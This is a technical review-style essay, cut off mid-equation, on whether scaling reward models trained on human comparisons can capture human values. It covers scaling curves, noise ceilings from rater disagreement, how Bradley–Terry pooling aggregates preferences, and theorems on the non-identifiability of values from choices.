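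The forum data also helped slightly with subjective preferences. When the team fine-tuned the 72B model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, it agreed with 64.8% of Chatbot Arena choices, or 66.7% if it had first trained on the forum pairs. With a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 pairs from other sources, the figures were 68.1% and 68.9%. The gains show that some of what the model learns from forum votes is useful once it has also seen the kind of judgment it must predict.

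The forum's subject matter had little effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained one 7B model only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board and another on pairs from the whole site. The mathematics model scored 62.9% on Chatbot Arena choices, against 62.8% for the general model. It scored 83.3% against 84.4% on RewardBench, and 75.0% against 72.5% on RM-Bench. They conclude that general human preferences transfer across domains. A more modest reading is that people who vote on proofs favor answers that are correct, complete and responsive to the question, and that these benchmarks largely reward the same qualities. Both models also left much of human preference unlearned, since they predicted only about 63% of Chatbot Arena visitors' choices, where guessing would get 50%.

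### Better labels moved the plateau

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 31 leading open reward models and found a plateau that looked quite convincing. Scores on RewardBench had risen from about 80 to above 90, but scores on seven newer benchmarks had not consistently risen with them. Changes to the loss function had not helped the 27B models it examined. But 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the field had been testing small variations of one approach.

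The Skywork AI team kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and changed the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after a two-stage process. In the first stage, people labeled pairs under a strict protocol, language models labeled similar pairs using those human labels as examples, and each round concentrated on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. This produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human labels, and language models decided doubtful cases.

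The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 across seven benchmarks. A 1.7B model trained on the curated pairs averaged 75.2, and an 8B model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8. But the 1.7B model scored lower than the 70B model on RewardBench (90.3 versus 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 versus 76.5).

Using an early version of the dataset, the team added 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage, and the resulting model was no better than the one they had started from. Adding more curated pairs kept raising the average, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8B model to pass the earlier 70B record. The team also swapped the winner and loser in pairs that curation had discarded and added them to the training data, which raised the 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The original labels on those pairs must have been wrong more often than right, at least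 by the standards of these benchmarks.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of response pairs under different conditions. The reward model they started from averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. When annotators also saw a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, the gain was 1.1 points. When they also had search engines and other tools, and were required to check facts and run code, it was 3.2 points, eight times the gain in the first condition. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to replacing hurried labels with considered judgment. An experimenter who had tried only the first condition might have concluded that more human labels would add little.

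The Skywork results also weaken the most pessimistic reading of WorldPM's flat curves on subjective tests. On human choices from the same source, Chatbot Arena, the best earlier 70B model scored 64.2% and Skywork's 8B Llama-based model scored 77.3%. Those choices are therefore more predictable than the forum-trained models' results suggested. Some of the rise may come from training pairs that resemble the test pairs, since Skywork's training data drew on more than 40 public datasets.

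The second stage of curation kept a pair if its label agreed with the team's reward models, and sent most of the rest to language models to judge. This removes careless labels, but it can also remove sincere minority preferences, because both can disagree with the reward models. A reward model's accuracy can therefore rise because the data improved or because the data no longer includes the people it would have failed to predict, and benchmark averages don't show which happened.

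These results also show that a fitted floor may mean little. Four of the Skywork models use Qwen3 networks of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 26 million pairs. Their average scores are 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3. Fitting the floor formula to these scores, with parameters in place of comparisons, gives a floor of about 15% error and matches them almost perfectly. But the Llama-based 8B model, trained on the same pairs, has an error of 14.2%, which is below that floor. In the Llama series, scores rise faster as the models get larger, from 72.3 at 1 billion parameters to 77.1 at 3 billion and 85.8 at 8 billion, so the formula gives no floor. A power law without a floor also fits the four Qwen3 scores to within 0.3 points, so the 15% floor may not hold even for that series.

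### Scaling without human labels

If human labels are the bottleneck, developers might train reward models without them. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts passages of mathematical web text in two and trains a reward model to score each opening's true continuation above those of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without human labeling. The training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on very large scores.

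Training on 11 million tokens raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average, and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. As the batch size increased from 8 to 16 to 32, supplying more comparisons per step, the gain in mathematics rose from 9.6 to 10.7 to 16.1 points. The gain on safety questions rose from 3.4 to 8.3 and then fell to 5.4, while the gain on the remaining subjects went from 0.6 to 7.7 to 7.4. The paper describes the gains outside mathematics as levelling off at a batch size of 16. The way the text was cut mattered as much as its quantity. Cutting only at the ends of sentences reduced the average gain from 7.7 points to 0.8, apparently because the wrong continuations became too easy to spot.

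Fan and colleagues suggest that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences may already be latent in text. The absolute scores make that claim look overstated. Their model based on the 3B version of Llama 3.2 gets 36.2% on RewardBench 2, where most questions ask for the best of four responses and guessing gets about 25%. The Skywork model built on the instruction-tuned version of the same network gets 74.7%. Instruction tuning accounts for some of the gap, but it would have to account for a great deal of it for the claim to hold.

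The paper also used its best reward model to train policies. A 3B policy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% on a mathematics benchmark, but it reached 39.9% when the reward model was replaced by the same network without the reward training. So about 13 of the 15 points came from something other than what the reward model had learned from web text. A cruel reply that fits its context is also as good a training example as a kind one, because a true continuation is only a passage that fits. It is therefore hard to see how this signal alone could scale to human values. The paper describes the work as a pilot and proposes the method to reduce the cost of human feedback, not to replace it.

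Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use another signal that needs no raters. Their reward model reads a reference response and two candidates, and learns to give the higher score to the candidate that came from the same policy as the reference. Human rankings come in only afterwards, in a shorter round of fine-tuning. In five models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss in the first stage followed

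$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

very closely, with no floor. Two things limit what this shows. The exponent is tiny: a 20-fold increase in parameters lowered the loss by about 12%, and at this rate halving it would take about 12 million times as many. More importantly, the loss measures how well the network tells policies apart, so the curve could continue forever without the network becoming any better at predicting what people want.

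The same study also shows that preference accuracy can level off while a larger model still produces better policies. After fine-tuning, the 1.8B and 7B versions predicted human preferences about equally well. But when Dou and colleagues used them to train four policies, all four scored higher on average across 20 benchmarks with the 7B version, by about half a point to 3.6 points.

### Slow growth without a floor

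Two studies from autumn 2026 measure what scaling does to the policy instead of to accuracy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much a policy can gain from a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons. In their mathematical model, the worth of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the policy can do no better than to choose the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of $m$ such draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, which leads to the bound

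$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. (A second bound depends on how far the policy may move from its starting point.) There is no ceiling here, but the growth is extraordinarily slow. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 22%.

The independence assumption is severe because it means that learning about one response teaches nothing about a similar one, and the reason to train a network is to generalize between similar responses. The formula still fits surprisingly well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70B reward model, which they treated as the source of truth. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the policies' gains. It fit clearly better than linear or square-root growth, but those are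 easy to beat because both rise much faster. A curve that eventually levels off would be harder to beat over this range. The labels also came from another network of the same general kind rather than from human raters, who can be tired or misinformed, so the experiment measures how fast a small network can recover a score that some network can certainly represent.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters while training a 4-billion-parameter policy, and rated the trained policies on the Elo scale. For judges that answer immediately, a fit across policy and judge sizes gives a gain of 136 points for every doubling of the judge, enough to win about 69% of head-to-head comparisons, and the 14B judge performed best. Among judges that reason first, the 8B judge slightly outperformed the 14B one, with peak ratings of 1507 and 1451, but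 two neighboring sizes are too few to establish a plateau. Generative reward models can also plateau very early for harmless reasons. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge that receives written criteria for each prompt stops improving after 3,000 training examples, which the paper attributes to the criteria making the task easy.

### Which curves would count

The following hypothetical result would count against scaling. Experts with time and tools label both the training pairs and at least 10,000 test pairs, under the same instructions. Their disagreement with one another puts the lowest achievable error at, say, 12%. Reward models from at least two families of networks are trained in several sizes, up to the largest available, and their error levels off as the number of comparisons grows. For the largest models, the interval around the level where the error settles runs from 20% to 24%, and the fitted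 curve predicted the error of the final run before that run. This result would be hard to blame on careless labels, small networks or an imprecise test, and a defender of the label claim would have to explain why the error stays at least 8 points above the lowest achievable.

None of the flat curves above comes close to showing that scaling current reward modeling cannot learn human values. WorldPM's subjective curves are the strongest evidence, since they cover a wide range of data and go up to 72 billion parameters, but the training labels were forum votes and the test labels came from other people applying other standards. Adding 12 million Skywork pairs did not help, but curated pairs continued to, so this result is evidence against uncurated data. Flat curves from 1.5B or 7B models are very weak evidence, given the 72B results on the objective tests. A leaderboard whose scores have stopped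 rising is even weaker evidence if most of its entries share training data.

Even a curve that keeps falling may not help the defender. If it falls as slowly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows, the label claim may be true only at a scale that nobody will ever pay for. If the curve averages over all pairs, it can fall without any improvement on the hard ones. WorldPM reports results separately for pairs where the longer answer is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is. This split is worth copying because a model can have respectable overall accuracy while doing little better than chance when the shorter answer is preferred. A policy trained to maximize that model's scores will soon produce many long answers.

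The most informative experiment now would probably be to repeat WorldPM's sweep of data and model sizes with labels made under Skywork's full protocol. If the subjective curves then fell, the earlier flat curves would have been due to the forum votes used as labels. If they stayed flat at 72 billion parameters, the next step would be to measure how often careful raters agree with one another.

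## How much of a plateau comes from disagreement among raters

When raters disagree, even a perfect reward model can't predict every choice, and this may account for part of WorldPM's flat curves on subjective tests. Measuring how much requires several people's labels for each pair, and it is easy to calculate the wrong noise ceiling from those labels.

### Estimating a ceiling from repeated labels

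Suppose five raters judge every pair in a test set. They split 5–0 on 30% of pairs, 4–1 on 40% and 3–2 on 30%. The obvious estimate is how often a rater agrees with the panel's majority:

$$0.30\times 1 + 0.40\times 0.8 + 0.30\times 0.6 = 0.80.$$

This figure is too high, because each rater helped to form the majority. Five people flipping coins would get 0.69 on the same measure.

A fairer comparison checks each rater against the majority of the other four and counts a tie as half a match. A 5–0 pair still scores 1.0. On a 4–1 pair, the four raters who agree still match the majority and the dissenter doesn't, so the average is 0.8. On a 3–2 pair, each of the three raters on the winning side is compared with a 2–2 tie, and each of the two on the losing side with a 3–1 majority against them, so the average is only 0.3. Overall agreement is 0.71, and raters who flip coins now score 0.50, as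 they should.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case of disagreement among raters. Fifteen listeners compared clips from commercial text-to-speech systems. On pairs with a clear majority, individual listeners sided with it 76% of the time. But most of this apparent consensus was luck, since when the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time.

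The two figures for the invented panel are still useful together because they bound the highest accuracy anyone could reach in predicting one more rater. The panel's own majority gives the upper bound, since it is computed from the votes it predicts and so does at least as well as any real predictor. The majority of the other four raters gives the lower bound, because anyone could use it as a predictor. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses the same pair of bounds for judgments of faces.

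A formula narrows the range further, at the price of an assumption. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and each rater independently gives the right answer with probability $r$. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A$ satisfies

$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

Two raters from the invented panel agree on 66% of pairs, so $r\approx 0.78$. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, used the three-option version of this formula to calculate a reliability of 84% from its annotators' 72% agreement.

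The ceiling also depends on what the test counts as correct. If each rater is right 78% of the time, the majority of five is right about 93% of the time. A perfect predictor would therefore score 78% on a test with one label per pair and 93% on a test that uses the panel's majority. The raw agreement of 66% is below both ceilings, so a reward model that exceeds human agreement may still have much room to improve. Essay-scoring researchers have often used agreement between two graders as a ceiling, but *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this agreement generally underestimates what a model can achieve against the graders' average.

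### Two measured ceilings

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared images from four generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. Across 4,320 pairs, the designers split 5–0 on 17%, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. The paper reports a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741, but its formula includes each designer's own vote in the majority. Comparing each designer with only the other four lowers the ceiling to 0.60.

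This correction narrows the gap between their reward model and a single designer. They trained a small network on top of a frozen image-and-text encoder, and it matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, which they describe as 13 points below a single designer. Against the same four-person majorities that a held-out designer faces, the model would score about 58%, only about 2 points worse than a designer at predicting the other designers.

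A single designer is a poor predictor, though, so a model can match one without reaching the ceiling. On the unanimous pairs, the model picked the winner only 65% of the time. Five independent raters should unanimously pick the less popular image by chance on at most about 3% of all pairs. Since 17% of pairs were unanimous, a perfect predictor should get at least 82% of those right. Disagreement among the designers cannot explain the gap between 65% and 82%.

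Disagreement among raters also doesn't explain a flat scaling curve in the same study. Vision-language models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which had not trained on the designers' choices, matched the majority on 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6% of pairs. The small network that had trained on those choices did about 7 points better, so at least some of the missing accuracy came from a lack of relevant labels rather than from subjective taste.

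Even a carefully estimated ceiling can be very uncertain when each item has only a few labels. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied a dataset in which an average of about 3.4 people labeled the emotion in each text. With so few labels, raters often agree on an ambiguous text by chance, so simply counting their labels makes them look more predictable than they are. Statistical corrections for this can overcorrect.

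A classifier sorting the texts into seven categories was wrong 38.8% of the time. Inoshita's estimates of the share of this error that no classifier could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and on whether he first removed likely annotator mistakes. (A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one.) The only conclusion that held in all his checks was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. So the classifier could be at its limit, or most of its error could be avoidable.

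### Repeat agreement on chat preferences

Asking the same person twice measures noise more directly, since it removes differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Where they had first called a response "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs. This reduces noise in the test, but high accuracy on it would be little evidence of accuracy on close calls.

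Among the reward models in the scaling experiments, Skywork's 8B model did best on Chatbot Arena choices, predicting 77.3% of them. Nobody can compute a ceiling from those choices alone, because each visitor votes on their own conversation and no second person judges the same pair. By the formula above, 77.3% would be the ceiling if two visitors shown the same pair agreed only about 65% of the time. If they agreed 75% of the time, the ceiling would be about 85%, 8 points above the model's accuracy.

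A smaller comparison in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) doesn't settle whether a gap remains on chat preferences. A panel of three language models agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Settling the question would take a few thousand Arena conversations with several raters for each, which would cost little compared with training a 72B model.

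### Slips, information and values

A noise ceiling measures only how much raters disagree, but its implications for the sufficiency claim depend on why they disagree. A rater may make a mistake and choose differently on another day. Two raters may have different information because one noticed a factual error that the other missed. Or they may want different things and would still disagree after a long conversation.

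An experimenter can separate these in stages. Take the invented panel again, where two raters agree on 66% of pairs. Suppose each rater repeats 82% of their choices when asked again a week later. We would expect this if everyone chose against their own opinion 10% of the time, since $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Two raters would then agree 82% of the time when they share an opinion and 18% of the time when their opinions are opposite. To agree on 66% of pairs overall, they must share an opinion on three-quarters of the pairs and differ on the rest.

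If agreement rises to 74% when all raters have the same facts and enough time to check them, real differences have fallen from 25% of pairs to 12.5%. So half of the original differences came from information, and the other half may reflect differences in values.

The calculation counts a rater's stable mistakes as opinions. A rater who always favors the longer answer, for example, will do so again next week. Memory can also inflate repeat agreement, so the gap between sessions should be long and the order of the responses should change. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) took both precautions, but it asked raters how similar two responses were, not which was better. The raters repeated their overall rating exactly in 16 of 24 cases. They also gave the top rating to 46 of 48 pairs of identical responses, so inattention was probably not the main cause of the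 changes.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so researchers have to guess why a reward model fails on a given pair. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs that a reward model got wrong even after training on them. The model had 435 million parameters, and the data were 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training raised the share of pairs the model ordered correctly from 57% to 74%. The other 26% comprised pairs it had also got wrong before training (18% of all pairs) and pairs it had previously got right (8%).

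The team then had GPT-4 Turbo label both responses in every pair for helpfulness and harmlessness. It found no difference between them in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ordered correctly throughout, but on only 34% of those that the reward model had ordered incorrectly throughout. On the incorrectly ordered pairs, GPT-4 Turbo therefore usually agreed with the reward model rather than the human, even though the two models were trained separately.

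Revel and colleagues think ambiguous or noisy labels are part of the explanation. When they read the pairs, they found many hard to tell apart, and errors were more common when the rejected response had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones. But two language models may also share a weakness. If several careful people relabeled the persistent 18% and mostly reversed the original labels, those labels would be at fault. If they mostly agreed with the original labels, it would be worth checking whether a larger reward model learns those pairs.

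### What pooling does to a single score

Differences in raters' values cause a problem that better labels cannot fix, because standard training combines everyone's choices into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that when raters differ in ways that aren't in the reward model's input, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

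The reason is visible in the loss. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of raters who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and suppose the dataset compares every pair equally often. Where the loss is lowest, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij} \qquad\text{for every } i.$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the response's average win rate, which is its Borda count. A response with a higher score has a larger left-hand side, so the scores must rank the responses by average win rate.

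Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine is safe to take. The policy can answer directly, answer with a warning, or refuse. Sixty percent of raters rank the direct answer first, the answer with a warning second, and the refusal last. The other 40% are more cautious and rank the answer with a warning first, the refusal second, and the direct answer last.

| Response | Preferred to the direct answer | Preferred to the warning | Preferred to the refusal | Average |
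|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer with a warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer with a warning gets the highest score, about 0.3 above the direct answer. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of raters will choose the direct answer over the warning, but 60% do. More comparisons with the same mix of pairs and raters will not correct this error.

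It also lowers accuracy. On fresh votes from random raters, this reward model would be right 67% of the time. A predictor that knew the majority's choice for each pair would be right 73% of the time, which is the noise ceiling if the rater is anonymous. A predictor that knew each rater's group would always be right, so some of the apparent noise in this case comes from the dataset leaving out that information.

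The warning may well be the best response here, since nobody ranks it last. But nobody chose the rule that selected it. If the developer leaves refusals out of the dataset, the direct answer scores higher than the warning, even though no rater has changed their mind. The rule also ignores how much each group cares. The comparisons will look the same even if the cautious raters think the direct answer could kill someone and the others merely find warnings tedious.

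### Richer representations and preference cycles

Raters' pooled choices can also form a pattern that no score can fit. Suppose one third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No three numbers can reproduce that cycle, and a Bradley–Terry model fits it best by scoring all three equally.

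In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask how such cycles interact with the network's internal representation of the responses. They prove that any reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which knows the pooled probability for every pair, by exactly the sum of two terms. The first measures the information lost when the representation treats different responses as the same. The second measures how far the remaining pooled probabilities are from any that a single score could produce.

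A richer representation can distinguish more responses, so a lower bound on the first term falls. But it may also expose cycles that a coarser representation had averaged away. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the second term rises as the representation gets richer, and conclude that a representation can be too rich as well as too poor. In experiments on simulated preferences and on ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest when the representation was of intermediate size.

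This does not show that larger reward models must get worse. The paper acknowledges that the frequency of cycles need not rise, even though its lower bound on that frequency does. If a richer representation contains everything in the coarser one, a reward model can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the lowest achievable loss therefore cannot increase. The intermediate minima probably reflect how the experimenters fitted the scores.

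The more important result is that when the pooled preferences contain cycles, the excess loss stays above zero however rich the representation becomes. A version of this result covers DPO. This is a real limit on learning one score from pooled raters, but how much it matters depends on how common strong cycles are. The designers' data suggest they may be uncommon. In TASTE, 6% to 15% of prompts had a cycle in the panel's majorities, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% that random rankings would produce.

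Opposing camps among the designers could also produce the low rate of cycles that Zhu and colleagues take as evidence against such camps. If three designers rank four images one way and two rank them in exactly the reverse order, the majority always follows the three, so the pooled data contain no cycles even though the two groups want opposite things.

### Predicting the spread, or each person

Developers could address these problems with reward models that still learn from recorded judgments. The model could predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. An ordinary reward model may give two responses equal scores because everyone is indifferent between them, or because half the raters love one and half love the other. A distribution can distinguish these cases and show the developer which responses divide people. A model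 that takes both responses as input together, instead of scoring each separately, can also represent cyclic preferences.

Another reply is to give each person a reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a method called PReF that makes this affordable. A network computes $J$ base scores for every response, and person $i$ has a weight for each:

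$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y).$$

One base score might track formality and another brevity. The network learns the base scores $\phi^j$ from many people's comparisons, so a new user only has to answer enough questions to estimate the weights $\lambda_i^j$. PReF picks the most informative questions, and 15 of these worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The scaling results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Predictions of individual preferences improved with more training data and larger networks, and the gap between network sizes shrank as the data grew. It may have shrunk because the networks were approaching a ceiling, or just because the task was simple. Most of the raters were language models playing assigned roles, because few datasets record several people's choices on the same pair. In one of the two main datasets, each simulated user had only two traits,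 such as a preference for short answers, which suits a method that adds up a few base scores.

The team also tested the system with 28 volunteers. It learned from 15 comparisons by each person, and the volunteers then preferred its personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). So even crude base scores, learned from simulated users, captured something about real people's preferences. The next experiment could repeat the scaling runs with real users and ask each of them some questions twice, to measure how close the larger models come to each person's own consistency.

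These methods mainly help the label claim. If someone consistently prefers confident answers because they can't spot the errors, a personal reward model will learn that preference as accurately as any other.

They also leave open whose values should count. In the medicine example, a perfect personalized model would give 60% of users the direct answer and the rest a warning. That seems fine if the answer affects only the person asking, but less so if they are asking on behalf of a child. A developer who wants one policy for everyone could choose the direct answer because most raters prefer it, or the warning because nobody ranks it last. Both policies are consistent with a reward model that predicts every rater perfectly.

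## What no number of comparisons can determine

If two sets of values would lead a rater to make the same choices, those choices can't show which set the rater has, no matter how many are collected. A larger network can't fix this failure of identifiability, because the missing information was never in the data. Several proofs establish such failures, but what they imply for reward models depends on what developers may assume about raters.

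### Many values fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem of working out what people want from how they act. They give the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer then has to split this behavior, $\pi$, into two parts. One is a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all the person's skill, biases and slips. A pair fits if

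$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every reward function $R$ fits the observed behavior $\pi$ when paired with a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Behavior alone therefore rules out no values. Whatever an AI system does in response, its shortfall under at least one reward function that fits the behavior is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

The same ambiguity affects raters. Suppose a rater picks the more confident of two answers 70% of the time. The labels would be the same whether the rater likes confidence, wants correct answers and treats confidence as a sign of correctness, or even dislikes confidence and keeps clicking the wrong button.

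A natural response is that many theories fit any data, and scientists manage by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces $\pi$.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.
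- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid doing exactly what they do.

Any program that describes a fitting pair can also produce $\pi$ by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs, so each absurd pair is at most a few lines longer than the shortest fitting pair, whatever that is.

A similar trick works on the correct pair. If we replace $R$ with $-R$ and the planner with one that flips the sign of its input before planning, the two minus signs cancel and the behavior is unchanged. But the new pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything the real person wants. Its program is barely longer, so simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a person's values from their negation.

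These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, since an artificial language could give the correct pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. They give two reasons: a sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and people disagree about which choices are rational.

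They conclude that learning values requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and that these can't come from observation. Reward modeling already makes one by using the Bradley–Terry model as its planner, which assumes that raters choose the better response more often as the gap in value grows. Reward modeling can therefore reach an answer despite the theorem, but that answer is only as reliable as this assumption.

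### Which ambiguities are harmless

Suppose the assumption is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited comparisons would still leave open. In their setting, an agent moves through a sequence of states and receives a reward at each step, and raters compare stretches of its behavior with Bradley–Terry noise. If raters can compare stretches of any length, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they only see whole episodes, two things remain open. One is the reward of steps that no episode reaches. The other is potential shaping, which adds

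$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Over an episode these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting state.

Potential shaping is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. Adding an arbitrary constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt is harmless for the same reason. More generally, Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they analyze meet this criterion when the goal is to find the best policy for a fixed environment. Failing to single out one reward function is therefore not in itself an objection to a method.

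Surprisingly, comparisons without any mistakes do not meet the criterion, because they reveal only the order of the options. Suppose an assistant can either give a safe general answer or guess the user's country and tailor the answer to it. The guess is right 30% of the time. A tailored answer is the best option if the guess is right and useless if it is wrong. If a correct tailored answer is worth 2, the general one 1 and a useless one 0, guessing yields 0.6 on average, so the assistant should give the general answer. If a correct tailored answer is worth 10 instead, guessing yields 3 on average, so the assistant should guess. An error-free rater makes the same choices between known outcomes in both cases.

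Bradley–Terry training addresses this by inferring the size of the gap in value between two options from how often raters choose the worse one. This works only if raters' mistakes follow the assumed formula. If they don't, unlimited data will make the estimates precise but still wrong.

Another harmful ambiguity appears when the environment changes. Suppose a reminder email helps half of users and annoys the other half, and the data show only that sending it is worth 0 on average. Helping could be worth 1 and annoying −1, or the reverse. In a new population where 90% are annoyed, the email is worth −0.8 in the first case and +0.8 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data determine only such averages, as demonstrations by a noisily rational person do, the learned reward can be anything wherever the new environment behaves differently.

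This result does not apply to comparisons of complete outcomes, because the rater sees whether the user was helped or annoyed. This is an advantage of learning from comparisons. But people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge the text before it has had any effect. They have to average over the possible consequences in their heads, so their labels may have the same problem as demonstrations.

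### Close differences and hidden ones

A rater's mistakes are unlikely to follow one formula for every pair, because some differences are much easier to see than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the model. The starting point is an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people pay a cost for information and buy only as much as seems worthwhile. If $q$ is the probability that a rater chooses the first response, then

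$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. $\Delta$ is the difference in value according to considered judgment, and $\beta$, which is never negative, is the attention the rater gives to that difference. The default $\eta$ is the bias that remains without any attention, such as a habit of picking the response on the left or the one with tidier formatting. Xing presents the formula as a simplification that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

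A pair can therefore split raters because the responses are close in value, or because the difference is large but hidden. Suppose 60% choose the first response, so the log-odds are about 0.4. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Default $\eta$ | Attention $\beta$ | True difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are close | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The first is much better, but this is hard to see | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
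| The first is much worse, but looks better | 0.8 | 0.1 | −4 |

When raters split between two responses, ordinary reward modeling always assumes that the responses are close. Mistakes here are especially serious for safety, since a fluent answer with a subtle and dangerous error would also split raters.

Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Larger networks and more labels only make the estimates of the same probabilities more precise. A prior belief about raters would favor one explanation, but the labels could never correct that belief if it were wrong. Xing's proof in effect applies the planner argument to the model that developers actually use, with attention and defaults as the planner.

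Without defaults, every majority favors the better response as long as raters pay any attention, and only the size of the difference remains unknown. But when attention is low, finding the majority takes many more labels. To identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's lower bound requires about 20 labels when $\beta\Delta$ is 0.4, and about 2,000 if attention falls to a tenth as much.

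The reason labelers split evenly on a pair affects whether developers should look for more pairs like it. If the split comes from inattention, each extra label carries almost no information. In the standard model, however, evenly split pairs are the most informative kind, so developers who use it to choose pairs would look for more of them.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can also make the fitted scores wrong when there are no defaults and the majority is right about every pair. Xing starts from a test of whether any scores could reproduce the choices. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds of choosing $A$ over $B$. Bradley–Terry scores that match all the log-odds exist if and only if

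$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0,$$

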